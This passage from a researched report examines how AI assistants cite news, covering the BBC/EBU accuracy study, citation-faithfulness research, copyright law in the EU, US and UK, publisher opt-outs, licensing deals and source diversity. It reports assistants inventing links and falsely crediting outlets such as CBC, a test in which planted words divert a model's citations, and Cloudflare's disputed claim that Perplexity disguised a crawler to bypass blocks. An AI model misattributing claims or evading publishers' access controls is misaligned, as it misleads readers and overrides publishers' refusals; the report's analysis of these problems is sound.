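Missing links were mainly a problem with Gemini in the BBC/EBU study, where 42% of its answers had no direct source. The EBU and BBC also found that answers in English were significantly more likely to include at least one link, perhaps because English dominates the models' training data. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye belongs to the EU, Gemini answered and added that such a widely known fact didn't need a link to NOS. Many readers would agree, but omitting a link is much less acceptable for facts such as death tolls.

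Besides Gemini, two other assistants invented addresses: Copilot for RTBF and NRK, and ChatGPT for RTP and NRK. Later models still do it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that when ten models answered research questions, between 3% and 13% of the addresses they gave were invented, depending on the model. Between 5% and 19% didn't open, a higher share presumably because some real pages had moved or disappeared. In a second test, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question, of which about 8.5%, or roughly four, didn't open.

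A working link can also be of little use. Copilot told RTBF's testers that bird flu outbreaks among mammals had doubled in a year, and cited only a page of Bing search results. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne complained of links to front pages and topic pages, where the articles may change by the next day.

Some answers cite real articles that don't contain the claim. ChatGPT gave SRF a detailed answer about China's exports, but many of its numbers appeared in neither of the two sources it cited. Perplexity told ARD that the broadcaster's news programme, Tagesschau, "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal", but the cited article didn't describe it that way. Yle's journalists called such references "ceremonial citations", because they make an answer look well researched without supporting it.

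Perplexity's long lists of links also make its answers harder to check. When VRT asked why the Gulf of Mexico was becoming the Gulf of America, Perplexity listed nine VRT links but used only three in its answer. The other six included articles about a mumps outbreak in 2012 and the abolition of first-class train seats.

In one case, Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on 1tv.ge, the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, and so answered that "according to 1tv.ge" he hadn't made one. No link could support that claim, because GPB had never taken a position.

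### Gemini and the Los Angeles fires

Incorrect or unverifiable sourcing claims, such as "according to RTVE and other sources", appeared in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

On 3 June 2025, for example, testers at CBC, Canada's English-language public broadcaster, asked Gemini how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. Gemini replied that the specific causes weren't known for all the fires, but that CBC News reports "highlight" the contribution of climate change. It then listed the main factors "according to CBC News", and ended by saying that CBC News "emphasizes" human-caused climate change as the critical underlying condition.

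The answer's five links led to NPR, the research group World Weather Attribution, a fire chiefs' association, Encyclopaedia Britannica and PBS, but not to CBC.

The claim about climate change may well be sound. Judging by their URLs, the NPR and World Weather Attribution pages are both about how climate change affected the fires. A reader who clicked would probably find support for the claim and have no reason to doubt that CBC had reported the same thing. But CBC's journalists couldn't find the statements in their own coverage, except in interviews with experts. At best, Gemini attributed the experts' view to CBC. If it had linked to one of those interviews, a reader making a quick check would have found the claim there, but the attribution would still have been wrong.

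The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was reacting to the request for a particular outlet's sources. This is plausible here, since an ordinary question about the fires would be unlikely to produce three mentions of CBC. But it can't be the whole explanation, because all four assistants received the same kind of instruction and the other three rarely reacted this way.

The instruction also does little to explain the missing links. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave to people's own questions in March and April 2025. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers, although no broadcaster had told it which sources to use. The researchers used the developer connection rather than the consumer app, so their 92% isn't comparable with the study's 42%. Three American foundations funded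 the work, and one of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, founded a publishing company.

Google can make a Gemini model give links. Its AI search summaries run on a Gemini model, and all 7,583 summaries that Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026 had at least one link.

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Still, 11% of the claims in those summaries failed the fourth condition. One summary stated that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Another stated that Coachella festival tickets were available on AXS, a site that none of the cited pages mentioned. Xu and colleagues used an AI model to check the claims, and two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts. They disagreed with only two, and in both cases the model had rated Google's claim too favourably.

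*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 33% of individual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran factual questions through Google at the request of *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI over its use of articles. Of 1,609 summaries, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources.

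Much of that gap probably comes from what each team treated as the source. Google's links can open a page at a particular passage. Oumi compared the claims with those passages, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of every cited page. The questions also differed, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a reader who looks only at the highlighted passages will often miss support elsewhere on the page. If "verifiable" means that an ordinary person can check a claim in a minute, Oumi's stricter test is more relevant.

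Google objected that Oumi's questions weren't typical of real searches and that some of the official answers were wrong. Wrong official answers would distort the 91% figure, but they wouldn't affect whether a page supports a claim.

Oumi also compared summaries from before and after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. Webb's figures show that these are percentages of all answers; among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. The comparison covers only 158 questions, so the 19-point rise has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 89% to 94%, so Google's summaries seem to have become both more accurate and harder to check.

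Even a page that supports an answer may not be the original source. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the research, describes an audit of pages that four assistants had cited. A detector classified about 16% of the 19,154 pages it could assess as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but where this one was right, a reader who follows the link finds another machine-written text and has to trace its claims to a source in turn.

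### Why the link may not be where the sentence came from

An answer can meet all four conditions and still not show where the model got its information. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish between a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, and a faithful one, which also requires that the document influenced what the model wrote. A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training, then look through the retrieved pages for one that mentions Berlin. The citation may be correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the page.

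One of Copilot's answers to NOS may have cited a page that wasn't the source of its claim. The answer named Francis as the current pope, then gave 21 April 2025 as the date of his death, citing the same Wikipedia page for both. The date of death must have come from a recent source, but the claim that he was still pope looks like it came from training, with a link added.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citation can be changed. They asked a model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

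The planted words diverted the citation for 145 of 1,123 claims (about 13%) on questions answered from Wikipedia, but for only 3% on questions answered from other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. These did no better, which suggests that companies won't get reliable citations just by training models to answer correctly.

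These were small, openly available models, so the percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT or Gemini. The percentages also measure how often planted words mislead a model, not how often its everyday citations are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues reported rates of up to 57% for a larger model, but without the control runs that Khan and Bhuyan added to see what the model would cite without the planted words.

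A correct but unfaithful link is usually good enough for a reader who only wants to check a fact. Such links matter more to publishers, because the outlet that gets the credit may have contributed nothing, while one that did contribute may go unnamed. Strauss and colleagues found that Perplexity's models typically read ten relevant pages and cited five. OpenAI's models seemed to cite nearly everything they read, but the researchers suspected that OpenAI's logs left out uncited pages. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) likewise warns against treating an answer's links as a complete record of what the software retrieved.

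### Claims learned in training

An answer is even harder to trace when a model relies on its training alone. In the data that Strauss and colleagues analysed, 24% of answers from OpenAI's models and 34% of Gemini's showed no sign of a search, even though search was available.

Researchers are trying to trace such answers back to the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of words and word fragments of training text for passages that match a model's output exactly. The tool can show that a sentence appeared in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of the output or as citations for it. A well-known fact may appear in thousands of articles, and if the model paraphrases it, the tool may find no match.

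Other methods try to measure influence directly. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues start with a text that the model has written. They adjust the model slightly towards that text and slightly away from it, and see which training documents become easier or harder for the model to predict. The documents whose predictability changes most are the most likely to have influenced the text. The method outperformed earlier ones, but Berdoz and colleagues call the underlying question "a fundamental open problem". *DataDignity* (2026), which ranks documents by how well they support an output, cautions that a high rank doesn't prove a document caused the output.

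Building traceability in from the start might be easier. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes models that make predictions using identifiable traces of their training data, so nobody has to reconstruct the connection afterwards. This doesn't help with the assistants people use now. All these methods also need access to the training data, which the big AI companies mostly keep secret, so a newspaper couldn't use them to check whether ChatGPT had learned something from its articles.

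### What content credentials can show

The campaign also asks for provenance. The news industry already has a technical standard for recording the provenance of photographs and video. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include the BBC and Microsoft, developed the standard, and Google and OpenAI joined the coalition later. Software attaches a record to a file, listing who made the file and how it has changed. It also calculates a short code from the file's contents, and the publisher signs the record and the code with a secret digital key. Anyone can then check the signature. If somebody has altered the file without updating the record, the code no longer matches its contents.

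Checking a publisher's signature works well when the reader receives the publisher's original file. An AI assistant instead takes passages from the page and writes new sentences, which the signature doesn't cover. Even a faithful paraphrase would fail the check, just as a distorted one would.

Signed articles could still help before an assistant writes its answer. The assistant could confirm that a page came from the publisher it names, which would help with imitations such as the video that passed itself off as a report by *Le Point*. An AI company could also sign its answers and list the pages it had fetched, giving publishers a record they could hold the company to. But the signature would only prove that the company had issued the list. It wouldn't show whether the model had relied on a page or paraphrased it correctly, or whether the page was true.

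For text, then, content credentials can't replace the slow work of comparing a sentence with its source.

### Who clicks

A link helps readers trace an answer to its source only if they click on it. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 countries said that they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. In the United Kingdom, the chatbot figure was 1%. The survey is part of the Digital News Report, whose sponsors have included Google and the BBC.

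The 4% is a share of everybody, including people who don't use chatbots for news. Only 9% of people in those countries used them that way, so roughly four in ten of those users said they clicked often. People may also overstate how often they check sources, because checking sounds responsible.

A British survey of 1,000 people found a lower figure for chatbot users. The polling company Ipsos conducted it for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body whose members want more visitors from AI products. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports for the AOP that 26% of ChatGPT users would click at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for Google's AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot.

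Both surveys rely on what people say they do. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, is stronger evidence because it measured behaviour. In the experiment, Google's AI summaries reduced clicks on unpaid search results by 38%. This means that fewer readers see the original report and publishers lose income.

The Reuters Institute found that people who click through from a chatbot are more likely than those who click from search or social media to want to verify the news or find out about the source. They are less likely to want more detail (51%, compared with 59% of those who click from search). An irrelevant link is therefore most likely to frustrate readers who are trying to be careful.

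### Who gets the trust and the blame

Most readers never open the link but do see the outlet's name, and their trust in that outlet is strongly linked to whether they believe the answer. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports further results from the AOP's survey. When people completely trusted the cited source, more than 90% trusted the answer. The share was about 25% for sources they neither trusted nor distrusted, and about 10% for sources they completely distrusted. This is a correlation, and people who trust the news may be more trusting in general. The AOP also has an interest in showing that AI companies benefit from its members' names.

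If the effect is real, though, it should be just as strong when the credit is false. Gemini's readers could not tell from the words "according to CBC News" that CBC wasn't among the sources. A false credit is arguably worse than a missing link, because it affects everyone who reads the answer, not only those who would have clicked.

Readers may also partly blame the outlet for an AI's errors. In a BBC survey with Ipsos, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. The foreword to the BBC/EBU study cites this as evidence of a serious risk to media companies. The BBC has a stake in that conclusion, and the survey question was hypothetical.

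The 42% may also overstate the damage to the BBC, because readers can only blame an outlet for an error they notice. The same research found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, and people with that much confidence are unlikely to open the link and compare. As a result, more of the BBC's audience may go on believing things the BBC never reported.

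## Whether AI companies must ask permission and pay

Under its consent principle, the campaign asks AI companies to get permission for every use of a news article. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom do not require this, though all three give publishers rights over some uses. As of November 2026, courts in Luxembourg and New York had yet to rule on the most important uses. None of the three imposes a general duty to pay for news either. Publishers mostly get paid when they can refuse permission and the AI company would lose something if they refused.

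The law may treat three uses of articles differently: copying them to train a model, fetching more of them when somebody asks a question, and repeating some of their wording in the answer. A company can comply with the law on one use and break it on another.

### Facts and wording

Suppose a local paper reports that the council will close a bridge for 11 weeks because engineers found cracks in two piers. Copyright protects the reporter's sentences and, to some extent, the way she selected and arranged her material, but not these facts, even if she spent a month obtaining the engineers' report. An AI assistant can report them in its own words without asking permission.

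A longer answer is riskier for the company. If it follows the article paragraph by paragraph, keeps the same details and swaps in synonyms, a court may find that it copied the reporter's expression, even if no sentence is identical.

But many readers only want to know whether the bridge is open. A one-sentence answer is enough for them, so the paper loses the visit, and copyright gives it no claim over that sentence. The paper can only object to the company's software copying the article earlier, which is why publishers care so much about the rules on training and retrieval.

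### The European Union

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception to copyright for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find things such as patterns. Anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder hasn't opted out. The opt-out has to be machine-readable for material on the open web. The directive came three years before ChatGPT, so it wasn't obvious that the exception covered training a chatbot.

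*Like Company v Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Like Company runs free, advertising-funded Hungarian websites. It says Google's chatbot, first called Bard and then Gemini, infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on a separate right that the directive gives press publishers over online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles. At the hearing in March 2026, its lawyer told the judges, "We are deciding the future of quality journalism," Courthouse News reported.

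Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General proposes a solution before the judges decide, which they don't have to follow. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He answered them anyway, and said that the text and data mining exception generally permits training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his views on these questions are provisional.

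He was less favourable to Google on retrieval. In his view, a chatbot that fetches an article and reuses it can infringe the publisher's right in two ways:

- It gets round an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, to reach or extract the article.
- Its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

The company that runs the chatbot is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to this use.

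Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports only the part of the opinion that went against Google. Like Company may well lose, because Szpunar thought the one example it produced didn't appear to meet his test. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes that example, an article about a singer called Kozsó who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool on the Tihany peninsula measuring 25 by 15 by 5 metres, though the article mentioned no pool.

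A close, faithful summary of an article is more likely to infringe copyright than one that makes things up, which is awkward for a campaign about accuracy. A publisher whose name appears on a made-up claim needs a different area of law, and *The New York Times* has tried trade mark law against OpenAI for that reason.

The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged the court to be cautious. If the judges agree with Szpunar that the training questions are inadmissible, they may not rule on training, and his view will remain only an opinion. Not all national courts read the exception broadly. In November 2025, a Munich court held that it didn't cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce.

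### The United States

American publishers have no statutory right to opt out of AI training. If they sue, the AI company can argue fair use, and a judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the company copied and the effect on the work's market.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations followed. In September 2026 Microsoft asked for a judgment in its favour, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the federal government sided with the companies that month, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. In October the publishers asked the judge not to rule that training is fair use, arguing that the companies want to be free to copy entire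 articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. By November, publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling on fair use, as Rijo reports.

Rulings by other trial judges don't bind the New York court, and they have differed. In June 2025, a judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence of harm. He added that training would often be unlawful where a model's output floods the market for the originals. A judge in Delaware had already rejected the fair use defence of a company that trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material, though that tool didn't generate text.

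The flooding argument is weaker for news when the only issue is training, because a trained model can't report new events without retrieving articles about them. Publishers therefore seem to have a better case on retrieval, where the product competes with the report it copied. Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity over retrieval in 2024, and the *Times* sued it in December 2025.

American judges have also found it hard to decide when a paraphrase infringes copyright. The judge in the OpenAI cases dismissed a claim about ChatGPT's bullet-point summaries of articles from the Center for Investigative Reporting, because the summaries differed too much from the originals in style and structure. In November 2025, another New York judge let Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and other publishers go ahead with a claim against the AI company Cohere, whose summaries followed the publishers' articles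 more closely. Szpunar draws a similar distinction.

### The United Kingdom

As written, British law is closest to what the campaign wants on training. Its text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies articles in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs permission.

But a company can train its models somewhere else. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, then dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training happened in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court held that a model that doesn't store copies of the pictures isn't itself an "infringing copy", so offering it in Britain didn't break that part of the law.

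The UK government proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, in December 2024. It dropped its preference for that option in March 2026, after strong opposition from writers, musicians and publishers. The government was still working on its policy in June, according to *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), in which the competition authority, the CMA, explains its new rule on Google.

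### How a publisher refuses

Most publishers begin with robots.txt. The file has to either block all crawlers or name each one to block. If it names them, a new crawler can get in until somebody notices it. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training material and OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search results. A third program, ChatGPT-User, opens pages when a user's request calls for it. OpenAI warns that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the visit.

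The legal effect of robots.txt depends on the country. In the EU, it can serve as the machine-readable opt-out, which makes ignoring it much riskier. A sentence in a website's terms of use may not be enough. A Hamburg appeal court held in December 2025 that such a reservation hadn't been machine-readable with the technology of 2021. In the United States, the judge in the OpenAI cases dismissed a claim that ignoring robots.txt broke the ban on getting round access controls, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

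A publisher that wants to block AI crawlers can use a network company such as Cloudflare, which sits between a website and its visitors. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new sites unless the owner allows them. It identifies crawlers by their network addresses and behaviour as well as their declared names.

Some crawlers may hide their identity. In August 2025, Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, told all crawlers to stay out, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity described what was on them. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity had used a crawler disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

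Newer systems let publishers set a price for their content as well as refuse access. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in 2025, lets them add terms to robots.txt, such as a fee per crawl or per answer. Cloudflare has tested a system that responds to crawlers with a demand for payment. These tools could save small publishers the cost of negotiating, but they bring in money only if AI companies choose to pay rather than get content elsewhere.

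### One newspaper and Google

Take a British regional newspaper that lives on advertising and gets half its visitors from Google. It would like to refuse training, keep its readers, and get paid when an assistant uses its reporting. These are its options:

| Step | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block GPTBot | Crawling for OpenAI's training | No search visitors |
| Block OAI-SearchBot | Use in ChatGPT's search results | Visitors from ChatGPT |
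| Refuse Google-Extended | Training and retrieval for Gemini outside Google Search | Links in Gemini's answers |
| Turn off Google's AI search features | Use in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Links in those features |
| Block Googlebot | All crawling for Google Search and its AI features | Its place in Google Search, and perhaps half its visitors |

A newspaper can't refuse training for Gemini while still allowing retrieval, as it can with ChatGPT, because Google-Extended, a setting in robots.txt, covers both. Publishers asked the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to make Google separate them. Google objected that publishers would then be "free-riding", getting visitors through Gemini while refusing the training that makes Gemini possible. The CMA decided it hadn't seen enough evidence to require the change.

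The fourth option is new. Before June 2026, a publisher that stayed out of AI search summaries also lost its ordinary previews. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, argues that Szpunar overlooked how this affects negotiations. Szpunar wrote that his reading of the law leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles. But he also noted that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search. Schrepel points out that a publisher could lose most of its readers by refusing, while Google can use another publisher's article.

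The UK has dealt with part of this problem. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 3 June 2026, requires Google to let publishers stop it from using content it collects for search in AI training or retrieval. Google may not rank a site lower in ordinary results for using these controls, or get the same pages another way, such as by paying someone else to crawl them. Most of the rule came into force on 3 December 2026, and control over individual pages follows in March 2027.

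Page-level control could be valuable to the regional paper because it would let the paper keep an exclusive investigation out of AI answers and leave its other articles in. Withholding its article on the bridge closure achieves little if two other outlets also cover it, because Google can write the summary from theirs. An exclusive investigation is harder to replace, at least until another site rewrites it.

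The rule has gaps. Google doesn't have to remove articles already in its models, and it may still use open-source datasets that contain a publisher's pages. The rule also covers only what Google shows to people in the UK. This limit matters to a publisher like *The Guardian*, which earns 38% of its revenue overseas. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google will offer the controls worldwide, but the CMA can't make it keep them outside the UK.

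Some publishers had asked the CMA to go further and require an opt-in, which would have applied the campaign's consent principle to Google. The CMA replied that its rule deals with Google's power in search and is separate from copyright policy. Others wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a publisher could block one without relying on Google to honour a setting. Google called this an "extreme structural remedy", and the CMA found that better controls would cost less.

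The CMA hasn't ordered Google to pay either. In an announcement, it said it expected the controls to put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate", but some publishers told it that AI summaries are now too prominent for them to leave. In January, the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) said the regulator would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding on fair terms. By June, the CMA was promising to bring that work forward if needed.

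Elsewhere in Europe, regulators have focused on Google's past conduct. France's competition authority fined the company €250 million in March 2024 for breaking commitments to publishers, partly because it had used their content for Bard without telling them. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI in December 2025.

### What the deals pay

Few publishers disclose what AI companies pay them, so most figures come from press reports. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that its parent company, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, including credits for OpenAI's products. In 2025 the *Journal* reported that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Dotdash Meredith, the magazine publisher now called People Inc., was getting at least $16 million a year from OpenAI.

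These sums are large for a newsroom but small relative to the publishers' total revenue. Amazon's payment is just under 1% of the *Times*'s 2024 revenue, and OpenAI's is about half a percent of News Corp's. The payments may still be almost all profit, since the publishers would have produced the articles anyway.

Amazon's contract with the *Times* covers training as well as summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa. So at least one large company has paid for training rights while American courts are still deciding whether it has to. Amazon may have wanted to avoid a lawsuit or to get an archive in a convenient form.

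The largest known payment is the $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors to settle the claim over its library of pirated books. The settlement is a poor guide to the price of a licence, because the judge had already found the training itself to be fair use.

Small publishers have neither the archive to attract an offer nor the money for a court case. The *Times* spent $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024. Marketplaces might help, such as the one Microsoft opened in February 2026, where publishers set terms and earn money according to use. Collective licences or a fixed tariff might also help. Szpunar accepts that individual licences would be expensive to negotiate, and that a tariff may work better in such cases.

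Italy has gone furthest towards making platforms pay. Its communications regulator can determine fair compensation when a publisher and an online platform fail to agree on the use of press publications. Meta challenged the system, but on 12 May 2026 the CJEU held that it may be compatible with EU law (Rosati, 2026, *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*). The ruling came with caveats and didn't concern AI. But if the court follows Szpunar on chatbots, a similar system could apply to some AI answers. That would give the campaign's principle of "fair recognition" a procedure for setting a price, which it currently lacks.

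### What AI answers do to visits

The campaign's supporters often describe lost visits as theft. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) presents the BBC/EBU study in those terms, but the study measured the quality of answers, not the number of visits. The *Financial Times*'s reported fall in readers coming from search is one publisher's account from 2025.

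Broader figures also show falling traffic. The Reuters Institute's *Trends and Predictions 2026* used data on more than 2,500 news sites from the traffic-measurement company Chartbeat. Visits from Google Search fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. Digital Content Next, an American trade body, surveyed 19 of its members in May and June 2025 and found a median decline of 10% from a year earlier, and 7% for news brands. The two results may both be right, because the second covers an earlier period and a tiny sample.

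Neither figure shows how much of the decline AI caused. Visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, also fell by 21% in the Chartbeat data, although people don't go there to look for answers. Changes in Google's ranking and a general loss of interest in news could reduce visits from both search and Discover.

Studies of individual searches give more direct evidence of whether AI summaries reduce clicks. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of those that didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of searches that showed one. Part of the gap between 8% and 15% may exist because summaries appear for questions that need no click. Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment, which found a 38% reduction in clicks, avoids this problem.

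The effect on a publisher also depends on how often summaries appear. Xu and colleagues found them on 13.7% of trending searches. If clicks fall by 38% on those searches and stay the same on the rest, total clicks fall by about 5%. Even if summaries appeared on half of a publisher's searches, total clicks would fall by only 19%. These rough numbers suggest that AI search summaries probably cause part of the 33% decline, but not all of it. People who ask ChatGPT instead of searching may account for some of the rest.

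That also makes it hard to say what fair payment would be. A company could reasonably refuse to compensate publishers for readers they would have lost anyway. Google has the data to separate these effects better than outsiders can. The CMA's rule requires Google to give publishers clear and detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features, which should improve future estimates.

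### How much of "no consent, no content" is law

| Use | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Allowed unless the publisher opts out, in the Advocate General's view | Contested, with a ruling on news pending | Commercial training in Britain generally needs permission |
| Retrieval | Unlawful if it gets round an effective barrier, on his proposal | Contested | Largely untested in court, but Google must honour a refusal |
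| Wording of the answer | Protected if recognisable enough to replace the article, on his proposal | Protected against close copying, with paraphrase disputed | Protected if the answer copies a substantial part |

Existing law supports the right to refuse more than any other part of the demand. European publishers can refuse to have their work used for training, and British publishers can now refuse its use in Google's AI products without losing their place in search. The courts could strengthen this right considerably if the CJEU follows Szpunar on retrieval or the New York court rejects fair use.

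An opt-in would need new legislation in the EU, because Article 4 leaves it to publishers to object. In the United States, a court ruling for the publishers would have much the same effect as an opt-in for the copying it covered, but if they lost, they would need Congress to change the law. British publishers need a way to deal with models trained abroad more than they need a new right. A general duty to pay would require legislation or action by a regulator in all three places, because a right to refuse permission doesn't oblige AI companies to buy licences.

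The campaign demands permission for any use of news content, which, read literally, includes the facts. Courts are unlikely to require permission to use facts, and newspapers should welcome that because they follow up each other's stories every day.

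## Whose journalism the answers draw on

When a publisher keeps its articles from AI companies, people who use AI for news get their answers from somewhere else. The campaign's demand for consent can therefore work against its fourth principle, plurality, which asks AI systems to "reflect the diversity of the global news ecosystem". The organisers don't say which kind of diversity they mean. There are at least four candidates, and each needs its own measurement:

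| Kind of diversity | What a researcher could count |
|---|---|
| Outlets | The share of news links that go to the top outlet, or the top 20 |
| Languages | Links to sources in the language of the question, and errors by language |
| Viewpoints | Links to outlets with left-leaning and right-leaning audiences |
| Local news | How often answers to local questions cite a local outlet |

An assistant that cited a hundred national newspapers from fifty countries would score very well on the variety of its outlets, even if it never cited a local paper.

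### A few outlets get most of the links

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) uses conversations in which people put their own questions to two AI search models at a time and compared the answers. The 12 models in the data gave 366,087 links between March and May 2025, 9% of which led to news outlets.

| News links from models by | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
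| Top site and its share | reuters.com, 22.8% | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | bbc.com, 3.2% |
| Share of the top 20 | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Number of news outlets | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

OpenAI's models drew on by far the narrowest range of news sources, with 35% of their news links going to two agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press. This concentration has some merit, because newspapers everywhere republish agency reports, and a link to Reuters may credit the people who did the reporting. Such links fit the campaign's principle on attribution, even when they don't fit its principle on plurality.

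The Gini index is 0 when every cited outlet gets the same number of links and close to 1 when one outlet gets nearly all of them. The formula is ΣᵢΣⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄), where xᵢ is the number of links to outlet i, U is the number of outlets cited, and x̄ is the average number of links per outlet. The index would make a poor target for AI companies because it can rise when an assistant cites a wider range of sources. If an assistant links to ten outlets ten times each, the index is 0. Adding one link to each of 90 local papers raises it to 0.43. Perplexity's models scored worse than Google's largely because they cited so many outlets only once or twice. The share of links going to the 20 most-cited outlets is a better guide, and it falls from 100% to 58% in the same example.

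The British think tank IPPR found a similar pattern with 100 news queries in October and November 2025. On average, a single outlet accounted for 34% of each product's news links, about four times the next outlet's share (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*). An AI model wrote the queries, so they may not resemble what people ask.

AI companies have little commercial reason to widen the range of outlets their answers draw on. In 1,534 of Yang's comparisons, both answers cited news, and people tended to prefer the longer one. Yang found no significant sign that the outlets' quality or political leaning affected people's preferences.

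### Viewpoints are harder to count

Yang scored outlets' political leaning by who had shared them on Twitter, using a panel of over 1.5 million American users matched to voter registration records. Left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% (OpenAI) and 26.3% (Google) of news links, while right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2%. Most of the rest went to centrist outlets.

Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias, and earlier audits of ordinary search engines found one too. But the score describes an outlet's American audience, so it may be a poor guide to a foreign outlet's politics. For example, it puts both *Le Monde* and the Chinese portal Sina on the left. The count also can't show how much of the bias comes from the assistant's selection of pages and how much from the pages available to it.

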